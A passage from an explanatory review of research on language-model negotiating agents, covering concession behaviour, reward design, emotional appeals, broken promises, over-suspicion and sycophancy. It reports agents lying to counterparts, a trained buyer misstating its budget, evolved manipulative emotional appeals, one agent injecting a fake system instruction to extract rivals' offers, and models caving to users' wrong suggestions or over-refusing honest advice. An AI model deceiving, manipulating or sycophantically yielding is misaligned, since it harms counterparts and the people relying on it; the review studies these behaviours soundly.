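| Opens at 3.04 times cost, concedes 55% | $304 | $192 | $141 | $119 |
| Opens at twice cost, concedes 43% | $200 | $157 | $132 | $119 |

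The faster conceder asks for more until the third concession, and it appears more flexible throughout.

The sales at a loss show how much a test of exploitability depends on the opponents. All 23 of GPT-4.1's losing sales and all 19 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were to o3. Neither model sold at a loss in 800 such negotiations with the other four buyers, so without o3 in the tournament, both would have seemed able to refuse every bad deal. Buyers accepted losses much less often, in at most 0.4% of the negotiations where no deal could benefit both sides.

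### Why the quickest concessions went with the fewest deals

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. Each round, it gave up 67% of the remaining room between its bid and the most it could pay, compared with 47% for o3, which conceded the least. If a buyer can pay up to $100 and opens at $60, its next two bids would be $87 and $96 at Flash's rate, or $79 and $89 at o3's.

This lowers the buyer's share because a seller who sees the bid jump by $27 learns that the buyer can pay much more than it first offered, and has good reason to wait for the next bid. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as the buyer revealing its willingness to pay before the seller has to probe for it. The effect was worst for buyers with little to spend. Flash took 17% of the surplus when its reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, where the zones were wider and mistakes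 mattered less. o3 took between 44% and 50% throughout.

Flash also closed fewer deals, which is surprising for a buyer that concedes quickly. It probably ran out of concessions. After two steps, the buyer in the example has only $4 left to offer. If the seller is still asking $110 but would accept $80, a deal is possible, but the seller expects another large step that the buyer can't take. Flash's negotiations as a buyer were also the shortest, averaging 5.72 rounds.

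The study didn't test this explanation. It compared only five models, which differ in many ways besides how fast they concede. It also calculated concession rates from completed deals, so the rates don't describe the talks that failed. Flash also wasn't accommodating in both roles. As a seller, it did about as well as GPT-4.1, so a company can't infer how an agent will sell from how it buys.

### Learning to hold out and learning to close

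Bergemann and colleagues also tried to teach bargaining to two smaller open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the models bargained with GPT-4.1 and received a reward based on the result. They tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against an opponent not used in training, o3-mini.

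Imitation training made the models hold out for better terms. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8%. The 14B model also captured more per deal as a seller, but its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then cut the 8B buyer's share to 20.4% and raised the 14B seller's deal rate to 99.0%.

Multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share gives roughly the fraction of the available surplus a model collected, counting failed talks as zero. By this measure, holding out didn't help the 14B seller. It collected about 38% before training and at most 34% after imitation, because it lost so many deals. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40%. The 8B buyer went from 12% to 28% with imitation, partly because it had negotiated so poorly before that imitation improved its deal rate too. After reinforcement learning it collected at most 20%.

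The reward explains much of this. A model earned up to one point for its share of the surplus in a deal, plus smaller amounts for well-formed commands and consistent offers. It earned none of that point if it made no deal or made one at a loss. Walking away from a bad deal therefore scored no better than accepting it, while closing a deal often brought a gain.

This affected the smaller model most. Before training, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 4% of the negotiations with o3-mini in which no deal could benefit both sides. The rate fell to 0.25% after imitation, then rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller hardly ever accepted a loss at any stage. The researchers propose an explicit penalty for losing deals and a wider range of training opponents. The result also shows that an agent can acquire a bias towards agreement even if no one rewards politeness, because the score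 gives no credit for a sensible refusal.

### Warm agents in the MIT competition

A much larger competition seems at first to favour accommodating agents. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition, inspired by Axelrod's tournaments, in which Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, they bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and the organisers measured how much value each agent created and claimed, what impression it left on the other side and how efficient it was.

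Warm agents, which were friendly and showed that they understood the other party's needs, generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, mainly because they reached more deals. Dominant agents were better at claiming value, and aggressive ones could secure strong terms in the deals they closed, but their talks broke down more often. An agent that takes 60% of the surplus in 70% of its negotiations collects 42% overall, whereas one that takes 50% in 90% of them collects 45%. Warmth can therefore raise an agent's total even if the agent claims less in each deal.

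An agent could be warm without giving in. One called "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to put building rapport above everything else, and also to use whatever it learned by listening to extract as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it, and it left its counterparts satisfied. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness, claimed little value because other agents so often walked away.

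This largely reconciles the two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly as a buyer because of its bids, whatever its tone, while the MIT results concern manner. An agent can warmly refuse to concede anything, or give away its whole margin in a curt message. Toughness can likewise be in an agent's offers or in its manner. o3's high opening prices didn't drive buyers away, because it followed them with large concessions, whereas "The Art of the Deal" was hostile to the people or agents whose agreement it needed.

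The MIT result has limits. People wrote the prompts as they liked, so the warm agents may have differed from the cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully they were prepared. GPT-4o-mini was on both sides of every negotiation, and other models may respond less to tone. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness. A cleaner test would send the same series of offers in a warm tone and a cold one.

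Preparation also seems to have mattered. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

### Knowing what the other side wants

To make an exchange like the one over desks, an agent has to know what the other side cares about and then ask for something in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much better at the first than the second. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. Each side had private weights for the terms. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. They repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

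The table gives the average results for completed deals, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the party's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's average fell, although the drop could be due to chance. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer's average hardly changes (from 0.57 to 0.56), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. But the failure rates are noisy. With neither side informed, talks failed 13% of the time in this experiment and 5% in a second experiment with the same arrangement.

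The models understood the information. The researchers used each agent's written reasoning to identify what it believed about the other side's five most important terms. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers reached that level more slowly.

The agents failed in the offers they made. Whenever an agent moved towards something it believed the other side wanted, the researchers checked whether the same offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. On average it didn't, and it often made those terms worse for the agent. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

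Sellers conceded more than buyers. They usually moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got no higher price in return. The price difference averaged less than $1,000.

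The agent had the information it needed to ask for more but still accommodated the other side, so ignorance doesn't explain its behavior. General agreeableness doesn't fully explain it either, because the same model bargained harder when it was buying. Perhaps the models had learned from their training text that a seller's job is to please the customer. But sellers don't always do worse. In the price negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran, sellers took most of the surplus.

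The final price mostly followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. An agent that adjusts from the first number proposed is easy to exploit, because the other side only has to open with an extreme figure.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down a trade before each offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. Among informed agents, the deals came no closer to the best available ones, and talks failed 20% of the time instead of 13%. Individual offers became tidier, but one side's sensible package often clashed with the other's, and neither side built on what the other had proposed. An agent can find the exchange in the desk example with one offer, but with ten terms it has to remember which concessions the other side has reciprocated and hold back the rest until the other side gives something in return.

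### Comparisons with people

Business-school students are a more demanding comparison. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used cases from an MBA negotiation course at an American business school and measured both the size of the surplus, or "pie", and how the two sides divided it. In one case, a job offer with several issues, 23 pairs of students created an average of 87.4% of the greatest possible joint surplus. The table shows how various models did on the same case when each negotiated with a copy of itself. The last column shows results with a "harness", extra steps in which the model tracks both sides' interests and plans each round.

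| | Joint surplus | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without help, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. No model did significantly worse than the students when it used the harness. Planning helped here even though the trade template had not helped in the car negotiations. The reason is uncertain because the two studies used different models and cases. One difference is that the template covered only the next exchange, whereas the harness also tracked the state of the whole negotiation.

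Each model in these pairs faced a copy of itself, so the pairs can't show who would give way to whom. GPT-5 therefore also negotiated directly with the students. In a case about the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, but GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In a seven-issue job negotiation with balanced roles, the students took 53.8%, which was not a significant lead. GPT-5 had the harness in that case, and the students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or beats trained students. The results show that a language model need not give in easily when it negotiates.

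An agent can earn an equal score and still have a habit of conceding. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three over nine turns. Each colour except green was worth a different, private amount to each player. They then ran the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of Bayesian agents, which estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and refuse.

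GPT-4o's groups gained about as much as the human groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's gained less. But people usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models sometimes offered as many as five for one. Such a trade can be sensible if the five chips are worth little to their owner. There is better evidence that the models conceded too much: many of their proposals would have left the proposer worse off. The other players accepted most of these proposals.

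This generosity didn't lower the group's total gain, because when one GPT-4o agent gave too much, another GPT-4o agent received it. A single GPT-4o agent among people, or among the Bayesian agents, might have done much worse.

The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, yet they gained the most, whereas aggressive agents in the MIT competition suffered from failed talks. The results differ because a rejected proposal in the chip game used up only one turn, and the players went on trading with the same partners. In the MIT competition, an agent that walked away ended the negotiation. How far an agent should push therefore depends on whether it will get another chance after a refusal.

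### What an agent owes each side

Surplus share measures how much an agent gains for its principal and doesn't count the other side's losses against it. Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should balance those gains and losses, according to two people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The company wants to know how lawyers behave when they negotiate, and how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the other party's interests, according to Colliander's summary of the story in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026).

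Some of the agent's duties to its principal are clear from the experiments. It should keep to the reservation price and walk away when no acceptable deal is on offer. It should also get something for its concessions, which informed sellers in the car negotiations often failed to do, and it shouldn't reveal how much more it could pay. But it should disclose its priorities when that makes an exchange possible. The office in the desk example can't arrange the better trade unless the supplier learns that the office cares more about delivery than about the payment date.

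Withholding a limit is different from lying about it. One of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from first to last, promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". It served its principal well by deceiving the other side. (How agents can resist such tricks is a separate problem.)

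Models also lie without prompts designed to elicit lying. Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 11.3% for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in negotiations over several issues to 50.4% in those over price alone, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

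Agents that lied more than their counterparts took slightly more of the surplus. If the researchers' scale runs from never lying to always lying, the difference in share between the two extremes was only about 3 percentage points. That is a small gain for the principal given the risk of being caught, and lying also wrongs the other side.

It is harder to say what an agent owes a counterpart it hasn't deceived. When GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss, o3 didn't have GPT-4.1's reservation price and was following its prompt. Yet every such sale destroyed value, because the item was worth more to the seller than to the buyer. In the laptop example, the buyer gained $10 and the seller lost $60.

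One can argue that o3 owed GPT-4.1 nothing more. A human advocate normally leaves the other party's interests to that party's own advocate, and an agent that protected both sides would let its principal down. The argument weakens when the other side's agent is known to fail under pressure. It weakens further when one company's model represents both parties, since the company then has obligations to both. A moderate rule would let an agent bargain as hard as it likes over how to divide a real gain, but require it to stop and check when it has good reason to think the other agent is accepting a loss by mistake.

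Such a rule would cost the principal little in a single sale and might help it keep its trading partners. However, companies can't judge from an agent's reputation whether it treats those partners honestly. In *PieArena*, GPT-5.2 had one of the two highest reputation scores despite lying about three times as often as Grok 4.

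## Resisting lies, threats and emotional appeals

A negotiator can put pressure on the other side without improving its offer. It can give false information (such as an invented rival bid), threaten to leave, refuse to compromise or appeal to sympathy. An agreeable agent tends to give way to all of these, but an agent that never gives way isn't competent either, because some rival bids are real, some threats are serious and some people who plead for help need it.

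### When conceding is right

In the laptop example, the buyer could pay up to $900 and the seller would accept $600. Suppose the buyer has offered $700, and the seller says that someone else has offered $800 and asks for $810. Paying $810 gives the buyer a certain gain of $90. If the buyer holds firm, it gains $200 if the claim is false, because the seller will settle for $700, and nothing if the claim is true, because the laptop goes to the rival. The buyer should therefore concede if the claim has more than a 55% chance of being true.

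The buyer might also be able to check the claim, for example by asking for proof of the other offer. If the claim is 50% likely to be true, checking first raises the buyer's expected gain from $100 to $145, so it is worth up to $45. If the claim is 95% likely to be true, checking is worth only $5.50.

A threat is credible if the threatener would do better by carrying it out than by backing down. A seller with an $800 offer has good reason to walk away from $700, but a seller with no other buyer would lose $100 by doing so. A threat can also be credible because the seller is stubborn. If the seller really won't go below $850 and nobody else has the laptop, the buyer gains $50 by paying and nothing by refusing. Refusing can still make sense if the two will deal again and the seller might learn to ask for less, as some extortioners do. Insults carry no information about the price, so a competent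 agent ignores them.

A plea of hardship combines a factual claim with a request for generosity. A seller who is desperate for a sale has poor alternatives and would probably accept less, so the plea gives the buyer no self-interested reason to pay more. The principal decides whether to be generous. A support agent with a budget for hardship refunds should grant one when the customer's story is credible, but a purchasing agent that paid extra without instructions to be generous would be giving away its principal's money.

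### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how language models buy from difficult sellers. The same model, Qwen3-30B, played every seller, with different instructions for each. The begging seller pleaded for a better price at every turn, the insulting seller used threats and abuse, and the unyielding seller refused almost every offer. A neutral seller had no such instruction. The test covered 128 Amazon products, with at most six rounds of negotiation for each.

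A buyer that made a deal received a reward of

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

When the budget is above the seller's cost, a buyer scores 1 if it pays only the cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget. When the budget is below the cost, any deal gives a negative score. Ending without a deal scores 0, and offering more than the budget or breaking the required format scores −1. The researchers also report a "bargained ratio", which they define as the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals.

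The table gives average rewards, with the percentage of possible deals that each buyer closed in brackets.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 (92%) | 0.695 (77%) | 0.499 (73%) | 0.117 (40%) |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 (73%) | −0.017 (59%) | −0.158 (35%) | −0.369 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 (92%) | 0.380 (89%) | 0.227 (64%) | 0.026 (7%) |
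| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 (91%) | 0.290 (83%) | 0.067 (63%) | −0.069 (8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 (92%) | 0.283 (83%) | 0.073 (58%) | −0.019 (4%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.007 (75%) | 0.053 (71%) | −0.345 (25%) | −0.523 (0%) |

GPT-5.4's scores against the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports lower scores, 0.126 and −0.001, but the trained buyer outscores GPT-5.4 by either set of figures.

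That buyer trained with reinforcement learning against a neutral seller run by the untrained Qwen3-30B, and it faced the three hostile sellers only in the test.

The other models' weak results against the begging seller seem to come mostly from weaker ordinary bargaining skill, rather than from the "artificial empathy" that Liu and colleagues blame. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's reward by only 0.02 relative to the neutral seller and the untrained Qwen buyer's by 0.03, while Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better when the seller begged. The gap between −0.017 and 0.695 was just as wide with the neutral seller.

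A sample purchase shows the difference in skill. The buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50, then offered all $56 and revealed that this was its limit. The trained model opened at $10. When the seller falsely claimed that it couldn't go below $30, the buyer lost nothing by testing the claim with an offer of $25. They settled at $30.

Hostility and stubbornness affected the weaker buyers much more than begging did. This is clearest from how often each buyer offered more than its budget:

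| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 10.4% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 10.2% | 36.9% | 52.0% |

### The deals that the trained buyer lost

With the neutral seller, the trained buyer closed as many mutually beneficial deals as GPT-5.4 did. With the unyielding seller, it closed 40%, far more than any other buyer. Many of those deals were therefore available, and the other models gained nothing by failing to reach them.

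The trained buyer lost almost a quarter of its deals with the begging seller, while GPT-5.4 lost about a tenth. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals and a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer still had the higher reward in both comparisons, so its principal came out ahead on average. But each lost deal wasted a gain that both sides could have shared.

The begging seller got little even when a deal went through. The reported figures don't quite fit together, because a buyer that closes 77% of deals with an average surplus share of 0.699 should have a reward of at most 0.54, and the reported reward is higher. The 0.699 average probably counts failed talks as zero, in which case the trained buyer took about 91% of the surplus in completed deals, on average. Counting failed talks, the seller would have received about 7% of the available surplus, compared with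 roughly half when GPT-5.4 was buying.

The trained buyer also learned when to walk away. A bad deal scored less than zero in its training, whereas in the training that Bergemann and colleagues tried, one scored no worse than no deal. However, the reward did not discourage lying. In the sample purchase, the buyer said it could go no higher than $30 when it had another $26 to spend. It was hard to exploit but dishonest, and it gave up some deals with willing sellers.

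### Emotions selected for profit

A buyer can also adapt its emotional appeals to the seller it faces. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as both buyers and sellers, in all nine pairings, to negotiate prices for 20 Craigslist listings. Before each message, the buyer's prompt named one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutrality. An evolutionary algorithm started with random sequences of these states and, over five generations, kept, combined and altered those that won large discounts quickly. The sellers had no emotional instructions.

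Buyers with evolved emotions saved more in all nine pairings than buyers with no emotional prompt or a single fixed emotion. Long and colleagues show these gains in a chart but don't state their size. In a separate test of the algorithm, average savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, and the share of talks ending in a deal rose from 90% to 100%.

The sellers had different weaknesses. GPT-5-mini lowered its price more for angry or disgusted buyers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for sad or fearful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro defended its price best and hardly responded to any fixed emotion, but it still made concessions to the evolved sequences. A seller can therefore pass a test with one angry and one sad buyer and still be exploitable by a buyer that adapts to it.

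Some of the appeals were also lies. In one sample negotiation over a $120 chandelier, the buyer pleaded severe hardship and got the price down to $100, below its own target of $108. The seller conceded in an equally sorrowful tone.

The sellers' prompts probably made them easier to persuade by encouraging flexibility and discouraging holding out over small price differences. Long and colleagues also evolved the buyers' emotions against the same sellers they used in the final test, so the evolved sequences might work less well on other sellers. Long and colleagues warn that sellers learned manipulative tactics, but only the buyers' emotions evolved in these experiments.

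A seller that concedes to an angry buyer may still get no sale. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave fixed emotions to buyers and sellers running on five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, yet those buyers reached a deal in only 0.4% of negotiations, compared with 15% for neutral buyers and 29% for happy ones. In half the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no good deal was possible. The angry buyers were prompted to be firm, and 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection.

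### Appeals without lies or threats

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of sympathy by forbidding threats and deception. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, though it could make gifts it judged reasonable. Another agent asked it for money to help either one person in need or a group in crisis. Fifteen agents played both roles in 1,049 games of up to ten turns each.

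Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave, and which agent asked explained 2%. Some of this gap came from three holders that never lost a game and two models the researchers had fine-tuned to persuade. Without those five, the figures were 22% and 4%. Asking on behalf of one person instead of a group made no measurable difference. Grok 4 gave away 0.3% of its money and Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30%, although Opus 4.6 was among the better agents at asking.

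The size of the first gift strongly predicted whether a holder would end up giving everything. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% when the first gift was over $50. The odds of a holder giving money on a turn were also about a third lower when its private reasoning identified the message as an attempt at persuasion.

Fine-tuning can accidentally remove this resistance. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, the share of its money that it gave away rose from 12% to 84%. The dialogues contained no instructions to be generous, but they had almost no examples of anyone declining a request.

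The game can't distinguish sound judgment from blanket refusal. The holder got nothing in return for a gift, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The same model might also turn down a trade that would benefit both sides.

### Broken promises over ten rounds

An agent usually can't check a promise until the other side has acted. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied promises in groups of five agents that played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. It then saw what the others had done and rated its trust in each of them from 1 to 5. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

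An agent broke a promise if its action differed from its announcement. The researchers called this premeditated if the announcement had already differed from the agent's private plan. They measured persistence by tracking the rate of broken promises across rounds, and exploitation by comparing the payoffs of different models in the same group.

One of the games shows why frequent lying doesn't necessarily cause much harm. Five diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap dish is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each.

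The table shows what happened when all five diners ran on the same model.

| Model | Broken promises, first round | Broken promises, all rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 96.7% | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 26.7% | $2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 98.4% | $2.99 |

Almost all of these broken promises were premeditated. Llama lied as often as GPT-5.2, but it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so the group did well. Opus 4.6 mostly stopped lying after the first round but kept ordering the expensive dish, so its honesty didn't raise anyone's payoff.

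In a public goods game, Opus 4.6's broken promises fell from 100% to 8% while its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 tokens. GPT-5.2 became just as honest but ended with an average payoff of 5.03, almost exactly what players get when nobody contributes.

In mixed groups at the restaurant, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round, while the others earned $2.37 each. Among four Opus 4.6 agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62 each. The gap was there in the first round and didn't close over ten rounds. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs mean that Llama still chose the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Opus 4.6. It had not adjusted enough to protect itself. The group's average payoff was about $2.06 with GPT-5.2 and $2.10 with Opus 4.6, far below the $3 from full cooperation.

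Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as empty talk. Llama's behaviour among its own copies casts doubt on this. It ordered the cheap dish even though the other copies had announced the expensive one, and the copies' average trust in one another was only 1.07 out of 5. This looks more like cooperation regardless of what others say than misplaced trust. Llama didn't always lose out, either. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents $1.53 each, according to the appendix.

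Groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 changed only what they announced. About nine in ten promises were false in the first round, and none were by the fourth. The agents' trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and earning $2.

### When suspicion goes too far

An agent that believes nobody avoids being fooled, but it will fail with honest partners. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) therefore measures both gullibility, the share of a deceiver's suggestions that an agent follows, and over-refusal, the share of an honest helper's safe suggestions that it ignores. An agent that ignores all advice scores 0% on gullibility and 100% on over-refusal.

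Neither *EvoEmo* nor *When Agents Lie* measured over-refusal. Liu and colleagues came closer by reporting deal rates, which reflect the beneficial deals that a buyer missed. But a buyer can miss a deal through greed as well as distrust, and their experiments didn't compare true claims with false ones.

*Four Bridges* (2026) measured excessive suspicion in a game where one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that voiced doubt about its warning entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. Recent models often voiced doubt, including Claude Opus 5 in 84% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 entered the room 75% of the time when it voiced doubt and 10% when it didn't.

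Some doubt was reasonable, because in the basic version of the game the agents didn't know that anyone had inside information. The comparison doesn't prove that doubt led them into the deadly room. But the researchers ruled out one other explanation, that agents objected to the warning because the group's plan had already assigned them that room. Only 15 of the 237 uninformed agents had been assigned it, and they were less sceptical than the rest.

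Suspicion can also waste money. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) found that models working with imperfect partners often overreact to evidence and buy too much protection. They also pay for checks that have no expected value. The laptop buyer would do this if it paid to verify the rival bid but planned to accept $810 whatever the result. The models also often fail to use the free evidence about a partner that comes from ordinary cooperation.

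## Whether agreeableness and sycophancy lead to exploitation

Many of the agents in the experiments above gave away more than they needed to. A common explanation is the way companies train chat assistants. People who compare two answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them. Training on these comparisons rewards agreement, so the model learns to accommodate the person it is talking to. When it bargains or plays a game, it accommodates its opponent too, and the opponent profits.

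Each part of this explanation could be true even if the next is false. People might reward a model for agreeing with them mostly when they are right, and a model might flatter its user but bargain hard with everyone else.

### How much people prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

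The five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used the Anthropic dataset, votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. In all three, the two answers people compared were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

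The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example after a correct factual claim. For mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. How much people reward undeserved agreement therefore seems to depend on whom a company asks and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could teach a model the wrong lesson, namely that agreeing with users earns a reward.

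### When sycophancy appears in training

If sycophancy came mainly from preference training, it should rise sharply at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* on three small open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) whose developers released copies from each stage of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows. The table gives averages over the three models.

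| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Gives flattering or evasive advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but lowered it in four others, so the net change over all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came after preference training, when a further stage of reinforcement learning made OLMo 3 side with users 11.7 points more often.

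This doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the small models may have copied the habit from them. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 17 models, that "alignment tuning" increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning reduced it. But "alignment tuning" often covers supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the two findings may be compatible.

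Companies also use language models as judges during training, and the judges' instructions can favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges that emphasised them. The trained models agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges played down the same values. When the researchers picked values at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

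The tendency to cooperate in games may also start early, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the internal push toward "Cooperate" in base models.

### Agents that take bad advice

A tendency to go along with the user is easy to find in recent agents. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to each task in six existing benchmarks, such as a guess about which file contained a bug. The rest of the task and the correct solution stayed the same. The table shows scores before and after the change on two of the benchmarks, and the average relative loss over all six.

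| Model | Customer service | Command-line tasks | Average loss, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 → 53.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 25% |

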